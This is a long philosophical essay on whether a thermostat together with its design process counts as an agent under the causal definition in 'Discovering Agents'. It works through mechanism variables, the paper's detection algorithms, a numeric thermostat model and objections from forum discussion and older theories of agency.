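# Whether a system together with its design process can count as one agent

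## The thermostat that does not adapt

An agent, in the broad sense common to philosophy, economics and computer science, is a system that acts in pursuit of a goal. The word is harder to apply to things made to do a job than to people, because the goal may belong to the thing or only to its maker. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) wanted a way to tell when a machine-learning system contains an agent, since a system that competently pursues a goal can do harm in situations its designers did not foresee. *Discovering Agents*, their paper, defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. It concludes that an ordinary thermostat is not an agent, but that the thermostat together with the process that created it is one.

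This is their example with some numbers added. A thermostat set to 20 degrees switches its device on when the room is colder than that and off when the room reaches 20. If the device is a heater, a room at 17 degrees warms up to 20 and the heater stops. Now someone replaces the heater with a cooler and leaves the thermostat alone. At 17 degrees the thermostat switches the cooler on, and the room drops to 16. That is still below 20, so the cooler stays on and the room keeps getting colder until the cooler reaches its limit or someone unplugs it. On a hot day, when the room is at 25 degrees, the cooler would help, but the thermostat keeps it off.

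The thermostat is intact and follows the same rule as before, but the rule now has the opposite effect. If its designers had known that it would control a cooler, they would probably have built it to switch on when the room is hot.

### What changes and what stays fixed

A *policy* is the rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. The thermostat's policy is to turn the heating on below 20 degrees and off otherwise. Its output may change dozens of times a day, but its policy never changes. Kenton and colleagues use "adaptation" to mean a change of policy, so switching on and off does not make the thermostat an agent in their sense.

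The *creation process* is whatever determined the system's policy, such as design, training or natural selection. The thermostat's creation process is mainly the engineers who designed it. Strictly, it also includes the householder who turned the dial to 20, since the dial setting determines part of the policy. A system together with its creation process is a *composite*.

A policy can come out different in two ways, and the thermostat case depends on the difference between them. *Adaptation in use* is a change of policy that the existing system makes itself. For example, a more sophisticated thermostat could record what the temperature does after each switch and reverse its rule when "on" turns out to make the room colder. After an hour or so, it would run the cooler correctly. *Adaptation by redesign* is a difference in policy that arises only because the creation process would have produced,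 or later produces, a different system. Examples are designers who would have built a cooling thermostat had they known about the swap, and designers who hear of the swap and release a new model next year. In both cases, the existing thermostat keeps its old rule and continues to chill the room.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, three of whom co-wrote the earlier *Discovering Agents*, describe a similar pair in nature. Someone who feels cold can put on a coat, whereas a species may adapt to the same cold by evolving thicker fur. The person who puts on the coat is the one who felt cold, but the thicker fur appears in descendants of the animals that first endured it.

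### Why the creation process comes in

Kenton and colleagues start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that reasons influence what an agent does. A firm, for example, sets its price where it expects the most profit. If it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, it would probably set a different one. By contrast, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe cuts the flow of water as well as a plug would, but it would not have been bigger if the pipe had been wider. This lack of adaptation shows that the rock's effect is an accident.

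Kenton and colleagues make information part of the test. People count as agents because they usually change what they do once someone suitably informs them that their actions have new consequences, and a few words are enough to inform them. Nobody can tell the thermostat about the cooler, because its only input is the temperature of the room. One might object that this makes the test unfair to the thermostat, since the firm gets to learn about its customers. But the thermostat does receive fairly good evidence of the swap when the temperature falls while the device is running. It does not adapt because its policy responds to a low temperature only by keeping the device on.

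Considered on its own, then, the thermostat is grouped with the rock. This is awkward, because the rock fits the pipe by luck, whereas the thermostat suits its heater because people made it to suit heaters. The difference shows once the creation process is included, since a different heater would have led to a different thermostat, while a wider pipe would have had the same rock in it. Kenton and colleagues give a similar reason for looking beyond the thing itself. They argue that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them, so anyone trying to detect goal-directed behaviour will often have to take that process into account. They admit that this may seem inconvenient, but they regard it as an insight. They treat reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, the same way. The training process is an agent, but the frozen policy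 it produces is in general not one.

Treating the thermostat and its design process as one agent is hard to square with the case of a plumber who picks a rock from a pile because it fits a pipe. She would have picked a bigger rock for a wider pipe, so the rock together with the process that put it there adapts just as the thermostat and its designers do. Few people would say that a plumber and a rock make up an agent, and the thermostat's case may differ from hers only in the amount of engineering.

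### Three questions in one case

The story of the swapped heater raises three questions, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

- Is the thermostat an agent?
- Are its designers agents?
- Do the thermostat and its designers together form a further, single agent?

The designers are agents, since they would draw up a different controller if they learned that the device cools rather than heats. The thermostat by itself fails the causal definition, for the reasons above. Whether the designers and the thermostat together form a single agent is harder to decide, because the evidence for it is the same evidence that shows the designers to be agents, namely that they would have built the thermostat differently. The facts fit a description with one agent that has the thermostat as a part, and they also fit a description with several human agents and a tool they made.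 Choosing between these requires a further argument about what makes many things one agent, which the example does not contain.

The paper locates agency in the thermostat together with its creation process. But in the discussion under *Discovering Agents*, the forum post that announced the paper, co-author Tom Everitt wrote that the thermostat inherits its agency from the humans who designed it. That sounds like a different claim. If the thermostat inherits its agency from designers who already had it, there is no need for a further agent made up of both.

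In the same discussion, Roman Leventov objected to the composite. Most readers, he thought, have a strong intuition that agents are physical systems, and "a system with its creation process" hardly sounds like one. He allowed that some theories of what exists would count the thermostat plus the months of its design as an object, if they treat a process as an object extended in time as well as space and any collection of objects as a further object. But such theories count every collection as an object, including the plumber and her rock, so showing that the composite exists leaves open whether it is an agent.

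Leventov also suggested that Kenton and colleagues should have used "consequentialist" instead of "agent", since most readers already have a favourite theory of what "agent" means. He had a point about the readers, because whether the thermostat counts as an agent depends a good deal on which theory they hold.

### Older definitions that let the thermostat in

The case for calling a thermostat an agent is strongest in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and animals. Its founding statement, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), grew out of wartime work on a device to predict the path of enemy aircraft, as Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*. The paper is about purposeful behaviour rather than agents. It focuses on behaviour governed by negative feedback, in which the margin of error between the present state and a goal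 controls what the object does. Its model machine is a torpedo that seeks its target. The paper does not discuss thermostats, but a thermostat on a heater fits the description well. If the room is at 17 degrees and the thermostat is set to 20, the heater runs until the gap closes. If correcting deviations from a set point is enough to make something an agent, then the thermostat is one.

Rosenblueth and colleagues also distinguished a machine's purpose from its maker's. They noted that a clock's designer has a purpose, but the clock's own movement is not purposeful because it is not directed toward a final condition. On the cybernetic view, then, the thermostat qualifies as an agent and the clock does not. On the causal view, neither qualifies alone, but each does when considered together with the process that created it. If everyone read dials anticlockwise, for example, clockmakers would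 have reversed the gears, so the clock and its creation process together would adapt to a change in what the clock's movements convey.

It is less clear what the cybernetic definition implies after the swap. With a cooler in place of the heater, the feedback has changed sign, so a cold room gets colder and the signal no longer corrects anything. Read strictly, the definition implies that the purposeful behaviour ended when the heater was removed. Since the thermostat is physically the same, the purpose must have belonged to the loop of thermostat, heater and room. But Rosenblueth and colleagues also describe patients with damage to the cerebellum whose hand swings more and more widely as they lift a glass to their mouth. They compare this to feedback that has turned positive, and they say that the purpose goes unfulfilled, which implies that it still exists. By that analogy, the thermostat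 connected to the cooler still has a purpose but fails to achieve it.

Dennett offered a different test. *Intentional Systems* (1971) introduced the idea of a system whose behaviour one can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. *True Believers* (1981) spelled out the method, which Dennett called the intentional stance. Someone taking this stance treats the thing as a rational agent and works out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world, and what it ought to want. They then predict that it will act to get what it wants, given its beliefs. For Dennett, if this method reliably yields good predictions, the thing has beliefs and desires, and there is nothing more to having them. Anyone can choose whether to adopt the stance, but how well it works is an objective matter.

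One worry is that everything will qualify as an agent. Dennett raised it himself with the lectern in his lecture room, which one could describe as wanting above all to stay at the centre of the civilised world and believing that it is already there. He answered that this description adds no predictive power, since everybody already knew that the lectern would stay put. Such a description is slightly more useful for a thermostat, because one can predict that it will turn off the boiler once it "believes" that the room is warm enough. Dennett allowed the thermostat about half a dozen beliefs and called it the most degenerate case that could hold anyone's attention for more than a moment.

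After the swap, the prediction that the thermostat will do whatever brings the room to 20 degrees fails, but one can rescue the intentional stance by attributing to the thermostat a false belief that it still controls a heater. Dennett required a special story behind any false belief, and here the story is that someone changed the device and the thermostat could not detect the change. He also noticed the underlying weakness, that the same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train with no difference inside it. Systems with richer senses and more ways to act respond to a change in their surroundings by moving into a state that works in the new ones. This is close to what Kenton and colleagues require of an agent, but Dennett treats it as one end of a scale, with no point at which a thermostat becomes a real believer.

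Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, shared Dennett's general approach but did not extend it to systems as simple as the thermostat. He held that talk of beliefs and wants is legitimate only where it unifies episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. An animal that gets food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells, meets this condition. A creature that makes one fixed movement whenever it detects one chemical does not, because a stimulus-response rule already covers everything it does. The thermostat's behaviour is just as simple, so it is excluded too, whether or not its heater is swapped. Bennett's argument also does not depend on the thermostat's designers, since he held that one can have reason to attribute wants to an animal without implying anything about how it came to be as it is.

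The causal definition is stricter than the cybernetic one and, unlike the intentional stance, requires a policy that would be different if its effects were different. Kenton and colleagues present it as either an alternative to the two older ideas or an elaboration of them. Their best argument for the extra requirement is the rock, which they use against a formal relative of the intentional stance published by Laurent Orseau and colleagues in 2018. That approach considers only what a system actually does, so it may classify an accidentally perfect plug as an agent. MacDermott and colleagues later softened the yes-or-no verdict, writing that agency comes in degrees and that a fish is more agentic than a thermostat, which suggests that the thermostat has a little agency. They also proposed measuring how fast a system adapts, with evolutionary and human timescales as examples. On such a measure,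 redesign could count as very slow adaptation rather than none.

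## The causal test for agents, worked through for the thermostat

The claim that engineers would have built a different thermostat for a cooler is causal, and Kenton and colleagues give a procedure for testing such claims. An experimenter changes parts of a system one at a time, notes which other parts respond, and draws a diagram of the results. The diagram then shows whether the system contains an agent, which variables are its decisions, and what those decisions are for.

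### Causal models and mechanism variables

A *structural causal model* is a set of variables, each with an equation that gives its value in terms of its causes and some random noise. The model's diagram has an arrow from A to B if the equation for B uses the value of A. An *intervention* replaces one variable's equation and leaves the others unchanged. The new equation can fix the variable at a chosen value or make it depend on its causes in a different way.

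The paper's main illustration is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right (D), but the floor is icy, so its new position (X) matches its choice with probability 0.75 and is on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse's *utility* (U), a number for how well things turn out, is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The arrows run from D to X and from X to U. A mouse that chooses right gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and one that chooses left gets it 30% of the time.

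Now suppose the cheese is usually on the left, with only a 0.1 chance of being on the right. The two percentages swap, and a mouse that knows about the change will go left. The diagram described so far can't represent this, because its arrows show how a choice leads to a position and perhaps to cheese, but not why the mouse makes that choice.

Kenton and colleagues therefore add a *mechanism variable* for each ordinary variable that represents how that variable depends on its causes. The mechanism for X is how slippery the ice is, the mechanism for U is where the cheese tends to be, and the mechanism for D is the mouse's policy. Arrows can also run between mechanisms. One runs from the cheese's usual location to the policy. Another runs from the ice's slipperiness to the policy, because a mouse that slips more often than not does better by aiming away from the cheese. These arrows run against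 the order of events. The mouse finds the cheese after it chooses, but the rule for where the cheese lies influences the rule for choosing.

Researchers who work with causal models usually assume that mechanisms don't influence each other. Air gets colder with altitude by the same physical law whether a country is flat or mountainous. Agents are an exception, because their policies depend on the rules that govern what their actions do. The main sign of an agent in the causal test is therefore an arrow from another mechanism into a policy.

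The models come from *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023), which added mechanism variables to the diagrams used for games, where one player's best policy often depends on another's. In those models, decisions and utilities are already labelled. Kenton and colleagues remove the labels because the test is supposed to discover them.

### Changes made before and after the policy is fixed

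Hammond and colleagues also explain why the timing of a change matters. In one of their examples, a worker decides whether to go to university, and a firm's automated system decides whether to hire the worker without knowing whether they are hard-working or lazy. If someone forces the worker to go to university after the hiring rule is fixed, the system will treat the degree as it always has. But if everyone knows in advance that a lottery will decide who goes, the firm can choose a rule that takes the lottery into account.

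The lottery is a *pre-policy intervention*, a change to the world made before the policy is fixed, so that the policy can respond to it. Forcing the worker to attend is a *post-policy intervention*, made too late for the policy to respond. To calculate the effects of a pre-policy intervention, one changes the game and then works out what the players will do. For a post-policy intervention, the order of these steps is reversed.

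In a model with mechanism variables, a pre-policy intervention changes a mechanism, and its effects can travel along arrows into the policy. A post-policy intervention changes an ordinary variable. If the experimenter runs hundreds of trials with the cheese usually on the left, the mouse has time to learn this, so she has changed a mechanism. If she moves the cheese in just one trial, after the mouse has learned to go right, she has changed only an ordinary variable, and the mouse will go right as usual and miss the cheese.

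### The two algorithms

Algorithm 1 builds a diagram from experimental results. For every ordered pair of variables, including mechanisms, it tests whether changing the first changes the second while the experimenter holds everything else fixed. If it does under any setting of the remaining variables, the algorithm draws an arrow from the first to the second. It then checks that the diagram has exactly one mechanism for each ordinary variable and no arrows from ordinary variables to mechanisms.

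The rest of Algorithm 1 picks out the *terminal* arrows between mechanisms. These mark the things an agent cares about for their own sake, as opposed to things it cares about because of what they lead to. An arrow from the mechanism for W to the mechanism for V is terminal if it passes two checks:

- V's mechanism still responds to changes in W's mechanism when nothing else depends on W any more.
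- V's mechanism stops responding to those changes when nothing depends on V any more.

To carry out these checks, the experimenter replaces the mechanisms of the variables that W or V directly affects. Under the new mechanisms, those variables don't depend on any of their ordinary causes. She makes the change through the mechanisms so that any agent present will know about it.

For the mouse, the arrow from the cheese's location to the policy passes both checks. The first check cuts off the effects of U, but nothing in the model depends on U, so the mouse still responds to where the cheese tends to be. In the second check, the mouse's position no longer depends on its choice, so going left and going right are equally good and it has no reason to respond. The arrow from the ice to the policy fails the first check, because the mouse cares about its position only as a way to get cheese. Once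 getting the cheese no longer depends on where the mouse ends up, it has no reason to care how slippery the floor is.

Algorithm 2 identifies the agents from the finished diagram. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism and a utility if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism. All other variables are chance variables. Decisions and utilities connected through terminal arrows belong to the same agent, and a diagram without terminal arrows has no agents. For the mouse, D is a decision, U is a utility, and X is a chance variable.

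This is a lot of experiments even for a small system. When a reader asked how much work the test takes, in the discussion under the forum post by Kenton and colleagues, Zachary Kenton guessed that it grows with the square of the number of variables. The number of pairs does grow at about that rate, and a model with four ordinary variables and their four mechanisms has 56. But Algorithm 1 as written may have to try each pair under every combination of values for the other six.

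### What the five assumptions require

Kenton and colleagues prove that the two algorithms together recover the correct diagram of decisions and utilities if five assumptions hold.

1. Each agent's decisions must be able to affect its own utilities, and each agent's decisions and utilities must be separate from everyone else's. If a human and a robot share a single utility, for example, Algorithm 2 wrongly treats them as one agent.
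2. Whatever the experimenter does to the mechanisms, each agent chooses the best policy for its utility, and that policy is best in every situation the agent might face. This implies that the agent finds out about the changes in a form it can act on.
3. Agents break ties in a consistent way. If two policies are equally good, the agent picks whichever comes first in a fixed order, so it never switches for no reason.
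4. Only decisions have mechanisms with terminal arrows coming in.
5. The experimenter can give any variable any deterministic rule that connects it to its causes.

The algorithms will find an agent's decisions under weaker conditions than these. Roughly, the model must include something the agent cares about, and the experimenter must be able to make changes that alter the agent's best policy and that its policy can respond to. But the algorithms may then also report decisions where there are none.

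Assumption 2 is demanding, since real engineers rarely find the best possible design. Assumption 4 matters more for the thermostat, though, because it limits what the proof can show. The proof shows that if a system already has a correct description in terms of decisions and utilities, experiments would recover that description. It can't establish whether a design office together with a thermostat has such a description. Under Assumption 4, whatever adapts for the sake of its effects is a decision, which nearly restates the definition of an agent. Someone can therefore accept the proof and still doubt that all such adaptation is agency.

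### The thermostat with numbers

Kenton and colleagues discuss the thermostat only in words. The model below is not theirs, and its numbers are made up to be as simple as possible.

The room starts out either too cold (S = −1) or too hot (S = +1), with equal probability. The thermostat detects which it is and switches its device on (D = 1) or leaves it off (D = 0). The final temperature is T = S + hD, where h is +1 if the device is a heater and −1 if it is a cooler. The right temperature is T = 0. The utility is U = −|T|, so it falls by one for each unit the temperature is above or below 0.

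There are four possible policies. Suppose the thermostat turns the device on only when the room is cold. With a heater, a cold room warms to 0 and loses no points, while a hot room stays at +1 and loses one point, so the average score is −0.5. With a cooler, a cold room drops to −2 and a hot room stays at +1, so the average score is −1.5. The other policies work out as follows.

| Policy | Average utility with a heater | Average utility with a cooler |
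|---|---|---|
| On when cold | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| On when hot | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Always on | −1 | −1 |
| Always off | −1 | −1 |

The four mechanisms are how often the room starts out cold, the policy, how the device affects the room (which includes h), and how the utility depends on the temperature.

The first case is a thermostat already on the wall, with the policy "on when cold". The policy stays the same when an experimenter following Algorithm 1 replaces the heater with a cooler, changes the utility to −|T − 2|, as if the owner now wanted the room two units warmer, or makes cold rooms more common. No arrow from another mechanism therefore enters the policy, and no arrows connect the other mechanisms either. Because there are no terminal arrows, Algorithm 2 finds no decision, utility or agent. The diagram does have an ordinary arrow from S to D, because the thermostat responds to the temperature,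 but that arrow doesn't affect this result.

Now let the policy be whatever the engineers would build, given what they know about the device and the owner's wishes, and suppose they always pick the policy with the highest average utility. They build "on when cold" for a heater and "on when hot" for a cooler, so Algorithm 1 draws an arrow from the device's mechanism to the policy. If the owner wants the room two units warmer, the best policy for a heater is "always on", which averages −1, while "on when cold" averages −1.5. So there is also an arrow from the utility's mechanism to the policy.

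There is no arrow from how often the room is cold to the thermostat's policy, because the thermostat can tell whether the room is cold, and the right thing to do in a cold room doesn't depend on how common cold rooms are. This relies on Assumption 2, which requires the policy to be best in every situation. If the engineers cared only about the average and the room was never hot, "on when cold" and "always on" would be equally good, so the frequency of cold rooms could affect what they built. Hammond and colleagues find the same thing in their hiring example, where the proportion of hard-working people matters to the worker's choice of policy if the policy only has to be best on average, but not if it has to be best in every situation.

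The arrow from the device to the policy is not terminal. To check this, the experimenter makes U equal to −1 at every temperature and tells the engineers. All four policies then average −1 whether the device is a heater or a cooler. By Assumption 3, the engineers choose the first policy in their fixed order for both devices, so the policy no longer responds to h. The engineers cared what the device did only because it affected the owner's comfort.

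The arrow from the utility to the policy is terminal. Nothing depends on U, so there is nothing to cut off for the first check, and the policy still responds to what the owner wants. For the second check, the experimenter makes T ignore both S and D, say by having the building's central system hold the room at 0. The thermostat's switch now has no effect, so all four policies are equally good whether the owner wants the room at 0 or at 2. The engineers therefore build the same thermostat either way, which means the policy no longer responds to the utility, as the definition requires.

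Algorithm 2 therefore labels D a decision and U a utility, and assigns both to one agent. S and T are chance variables, although T would have been the utility if the model had left out U.

### Why the timing of the swap decides the verdict

The thermostat could be physically identical in both versions of the model, but the policy variable stands for something different in each. In one version, it stands for the rule in a thermostat that already exists, so the experimenter makes every change to the heater after the policy is fixed. In the other, it stands for the rule that the engineers will choose, so the changes come before the policy is fixed. The test's verdict depends on this timing.

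Timing matters just as much within the second version. Suppose the engineers expect a heater. If someone tells them before they start that it will be a cooler, they build "on when hot", and the average stays at −0.5. If someone swaps in the cooler after they have built "on when cold", the average falls to −1.5, as it does for the thermostat alone. When the test classifies the composite as an agent, it does so only because of changes that the engineers learn about before they build the thermostat.

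A change can also come before one person's choice and after another's. *Discovering Agents* divides interventions into those that agents can respond to and those they can't, whereas *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) lets each agent see only some of them. The second approach fits the thermostat because the engineers build the rule but the householder sets the dial. A swap in her living room comes too late for the engineers, but if she notices it, she can turn the dial all the way up or down to keep the cooler permanently on or off. Either setting raises the average from −1.5 to −1, still below the −0.5 that a redesign would achieve. If the policy includes the dial setting, it responds to the device and to what she wants, so the thermostat together with the householder passes the test without help from the engineers.

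The result also depends on how demanding the engineers are. Hammond and colleagues allow agents to settle for any policy within a certain margin of the best one. If the engineers' margin is one point, "on when cold" is still acceptable for a cooler, since it averages −1.5 and the best policy averages −0.5. Engineers who keep an old design whenever it is good enough would then change nothing, and the swap would reveal no agent. Only a more drastic change, such as a much more powerful cooler, would show that they adapt.

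A more recent definition gives the same results for the thermostat. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) counts a mechanism variable as an agent, relative to a utility, if it responds rationally to that utility. The modeller chooses the utility function instead of finding it by looking for terminal arrows. Relative to −|T|, the engineers' choice of policy counts as an agent, because it is best for whichever device they expect. The fixed policy of an existing thermostat doesn't, because it is the best of the four policies for a heater but the worst for a cooler.

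### Who decides what counts as a mechanism

The model above began with a list of mechanisms, and a critic could reasonably ask where the list came from. Ryan Carey, who co-wrote the paper by Hammond and colleagues, raised this problem in the discussion under the post by Kenton and colleagues. He thought the definition works well once someone has divided the variables neatly into ordinary ones and mechanisms. A physical system doesn't come divided this way. To apply the test to one, he wrote, we need to know what counts as a policy, and which of the policy's causes count as representations of its influence on the world. These causes can only be representations, because an action can't go back and cause the policy that produced it.

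The thermostat's engineers illustrate Carey's point about representations. They have never seen the heater in a given house. They respond to a specification sheet, and if the sheet lists a cooler as a heater, they will build the wrong thermostat. The arrow from the device to the policy goes through that sheet and through what the engineers believe after reading it. Someone has to decide how accurate their beliefs must be for the arrow to count. Carey doubted that such questions have objectively right or wrong answers. On his reading, the definition shows how hard it is to identify agents more than it shows how to identify them.

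Roman Leventov, who also objected to treating a system and its creation process as one agent, agreed that there is no clear boundary between ordinary variables and mechanism variables. One of his examples is a 2021 paper in which Langlois and Everitt drew an agent's policy as an ordinary variable. *Discovering Agents*, which Everitt also co-wrote, treats the policy as a mechanism and acknowledges that the earlier drawing led to some confusion. Experts have classified the policy differently in two papers, so the boundary is not obvious from looking at the system.

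Leventov's more basic worry was that mechanisms that nobody can change, and that can be observed only through their effects, exist only in the modeller's imagination. In the mouse example, he would put the mechanisms in the mouse's brain, as beliefs about the ice and the cheese that it learns from experience. The arrows should then run from what the mouse observes to the mechanisms, the opposite of how Kenton and colleagues draw them. They advise modellers that it should be clear how to measure and change every variable, including mechanisms. Leventov agreed with this advice but thought that much of their paper conflicts with it. The heater is easy to change, since anyone can unscrew it and install a cooler, but a belief in a mouse's brain is much harder to change directly.

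*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) makes the worry specific with a model that has the same causal structure as the mouse example but classifies none of its variables as mechanisms. The algorithms find an agent in the original model but not in the new one, even though the two are essentially the same. To avoid this problem, the paper defines goal-directedness in ordinary causal models, without mechanism variables.

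The same thing can happen with the thermostat. Suppose a modeller treats h and the policy as two more ordinary variables, so that the engineers observe the type of device and set the policy in response. Their practice of building "on when cold" for heaters and "on when hot" for coolers is now a fixed rule from observation to action, like the thermostat's own rule, which maps the temperature to a switch position. If no arrow leads into the engineers' rule from another mechanism, the engineers don't count as an agent under the test either. To show that they do, the modeller would have to show that their rule responds to a further change, such as customers starting to want the opposite of what they used to want.

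### Everitt's reply and the repeated game

Everitt agreed with Carey that the formalism relies on a division of the variables, but he thought he and his co-authors should have given more prominence to Appendix B of their paper. He wrote that the appendix shows how a natural division arises if one knows only the ordinary variables of a game that someone plays repeatedly.

The example in the appendix is a bandit algorithm, a program that repeatedly chooses one of several slot-machine arms and receives a reward. Kenton and colleagues start with two rounds, where the choice of arm in each round affects that round's reward. They then add a mechanism for each choice and each reward. Because the program learns, its policy in round two depends on the arm it chose and the reward it got in round one. The diagram therefore has a path from the mechanism for the round-one reward, through that reward,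 to the policy in round two.

Next, they remove the choice and the reward of round one from the diagram but keep their effects, which turns that path into a single arrow from the reward mechanism to the later policy. Finally, they merge the two reward mechanisms into one, and do the same with the two policies. Observing the merged policy means observing the policy in round two, but intervening on it means setting the policy in both rounds. The diagram now has one choice and one reward, each with one mechanism, and an arrow from the reward's mechanism to the policy. Because that arrow is terminal, Algorithm 2 correctly labels the choice a decision and the reward a utility.

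This answer is good but limited. In a repeated game, ordinary variables are what happens afresh in each round, and mechanisms govern them from round to round, so nobody has to decide case by case which is which. This also explains the arrow into the policy, which stands for a series of ordinary events in which the program tries an arm, gets a result and adjusts.

But someone still has to decide what a round is, and for the thermostat that choice determines whether there is an agent. If a round is an hour in one house, a cold room in the first hour has no effect on the thermostat's policy in the second, so there is no path from the device to the later policy and no agent. If a round is a generation of the product, customers with coolers complain about the first model, and the engineers read the complaints and change the second. This creates a path, so the composite is an agent. Both are legitimate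 repeated games involving the same thermostat. Appendix B shows how to divide the variables once someone has picked a game, but it gives no reason to pick one over the other.

Everitt replied to the question about how much computation was needed by saying that the work is valuable mainly because it clarifies concepts, and that whether practical algorithms exist is almost irrelevant. This is a reasonable answer to someone worried about running thousands of experiments. It is a much weaker answer to Carey, because what counts as a policy is a conceptual question that unlimited experiments wouldn't settle.

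### Learning that takes no time

In a short forum post about the paper, Darcy listed several problems that need solving before the method can be used on real systems. One was that the model has no dynamics and no learning. In the model, agents switch to their new best policies as soon as the experimenter edits a mechanism. Real mice, programs and design offices need time and evidence to adapt, and some never find the best policy.

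Leventov objected to the treatment of time for the opposite reason. In the repeated version of the mouse example, the policy can change between rounds but not during one. He thought this assumption was dangerous for agents that reflect on their own policies, as people do. A person may abandon a policy halfway through a round after one bad experience, and anyone dealing with that person can take this into account. For example, a householder who comes home to a freezing room and finds the cooler running will turn the dial right away, without waiting for the next round.

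Appendix B partly answers Darcy, because it includes learning. The program's experience in the first round changes its policy in the second, and the single arrow in the final diagram summarises that process. But the arrow doesn't show how long the learning takes. Kenton and colleagues suggest measuring a mechanism by observing many rounds after learning has settled down, and they note that complete precision would require infinitely many. The diagram leaves out whatever happens before learning settles. It also leaves out any swap between rounds, since the merged mechanism has to be the same in all of them.

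The missing time matters a great deal for the thermostat. A thermostat that can adapt in use might average −1.5 for an hour after the swap and −0.5 from then on. With adaptation by redesign, the old thermostats would keep averaging −1.5 for as long as they stayed on the wall. The finished diagram shows both kinds of adaptation the same way, as an arrow from the device to the policy.

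## What it commits us to that the designers would have built it differently

When a thermostat is considered together with its creation process, the arrow from the device to the policy rests on a claim about what the designers would have done. Kenton and colleagues write that if the designers had been aware of the change to the heater, they "would likely have designed the thermostat differently". Whether this is true depends on details the example leaves out.

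### Which designers, and what they would have known

A thermostat has many designers. One company makes the temperature sensor, another writes the software, and a product manager decides what the thermostat should do. If the thermostat were meant to control a cooler instead of a heater, the sensor maker would change nothing, since the sensor only measures temperature. If the thermostat has separate terminals for heating and cooling, the installer could just move a wire, and nobody else would have to do anything differently.

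The answer also depends on what the designers learn. If they learn that one customer will replace her heater with a cooler, they will probably build the same thermostat and perhaps add a warning to the manual. If they learn that every customer has a cooler, they will build a thermostat that switches on when the room is hot. If they learn that customers will keep swapping between heaters and coolers, they might build a thermostat that adapts in use, which would be an agent on its own, without its designers.

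*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts a version of the causal definition that depends on knowledge. It defines an agent as something that would change its policy if it knew that its decisions had different effects. This works for a person or a mouse, which can learn about the change and act on it. With a thermostat, only the engineers can know anything, but the thermostat acts on the room. The composite fits this definition only if the engineers' knowledge counts as the composite's, and counting it that way already treats them and the thermostat as one agent.

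The designers might also cancel the product. In the model with heaters and coolers, a cooler with no thermostat stays off, which gives an average of −1. That is better than the −1.5 from the old design but worse than the −0.5 from a redesign, so a firm that cared only about comfort would redesign. A firm that cared about profit might find that a cooling thermostat would cost more to develop than it would earn, and sell nothing. Kenton and colleagues advise that a variable's possible values should cover every outcome, so "no thermostat" has to be one of the policy's possible values. Cancelling then counts as adapting, and the composite would pass the test because half of it, the thermostat, would not exist if the device were a cooler.

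A defender of the test can accept all this. Algorithm 1 draws an arrow if the policy responds to the device under at least one setting of the other variables, so it is enough that the designers would have acted differently in one such setting. The vagueness about what they would have done is then harmless, but many things besides thermostats will also meet such a weak requirement.

The claim can also be false when the designers had a good reason for what they built. AI safety researcher Daniel Filan found a similar problem for definitions of optimisation in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. The title refers to thought experiments against the principle that people are morally responsible only if they could have done otherwise. Filan adapted these to construct optimisers that fail a test based on what would have happened without the optimiser.

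One can build the same kind of case for the thermostat. Suppose the engineers choose "on when cold" because they expect a heater. Unknown to them, the factory manager has a warehouse full of "on when cold" circuit boards and would have fitted those whatever the drawings specified. He never has to interfere, because the drawings happen to specify the boards he has. The engineers reason exactly as they would have without him, but customers with coolers would have received the same thermostat, so the composite seems to fail the test. A modeller can still show that the engineers are agents by adding their drawings to the model, since the drawings would have been different for a cooler. But the adaptation is then in the engineers and their drawings, not in the thermostat.

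### Whether it would have been the same thermostat

Suppose the engineers had learned in time that every customer has a cooler, and had built a thermostat that turns on when it is hot. It would still be unclear whether any one thing had adapted, because that thermostat may not be the same one that is now on the wall.

The philosopher Saul Kripke argued in *Naming and Necessity*, a series of lectures he gave in 1970, that an object could not have had a completely different origin. In one of his examples, the maker of a wooden table could have made one that looked just like it from another block of wood, or even from ice, but that would have been a different table. By the same reasoning, a cooling thermostat made from other metal and plastic would be a different thermostat, not this one with a different policy. The case is less clear if the factory would have used the same parts and only put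 a contact on the other side of a metal strip, because Kripke's argument does not imply that the same materials always make the same object.

If the composite consists of this particular thermostat and the process that made it, then designers who built a different thermostat would have produced a different composite. One composite would have existed instead of the other, and neither would have adapted. This problem doesn't arise when a thermostat reverses its own rule during use, because it is the same object before and after.

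One solution is to identify the composite with a project, such as the firm's effort to make a room controller. A project can survive a change of product, as a football club survives a change of players. But then it is the firm that adapts, and the thermostat is just its product. Another solution is to identify the composite by its type of product, so that "the firm's basic thermostat" could have had a different rule. But only individual thermostats heat rooms, and each of them keeps the rule it has.

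Kenton and colleagues could reply that causal models do not need to keep track of objects. The thermostat's output variable stands for the output of whatever controls the device, and its mechanism stands for that controller's rule, whatever hardware follows it. This is correct, and it makes the test coherent. But the test then finds adaptation in a role that different objects could fill, which doesn't show that the object now filling it is part of an agent. The engineers are the only part of the composite that clearly exists in both scenarios, as the same people with different information.

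### A cut rock, a bottle cap and a door key

Kenton and colleagues' rock is not an agent, but the result is different for a rock that a plumber cuts to fit a pipe. She would cut a bigger rock for a wider pipe, and a smaller one if she wanted to slow the water instead of stopping it. If the water company had already shut off the supply, the rock could not affect the flow, and she would have no reason to match it to the pipe. The rock therefore passes the same checks as the thermostat. Its size is a decision, the purpose of that decision is to control the flow of water, and the rock together with its creation process is an agent.

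The fact that a rock observes nothing does not rule out its having a policy. The mouse in the paper's main example chooses left or right without observing anything first, and its policy is just which way it goes. In an appendix to the paper, even a thermometer is labelled a decision if the modeller leaves out its blueprint.

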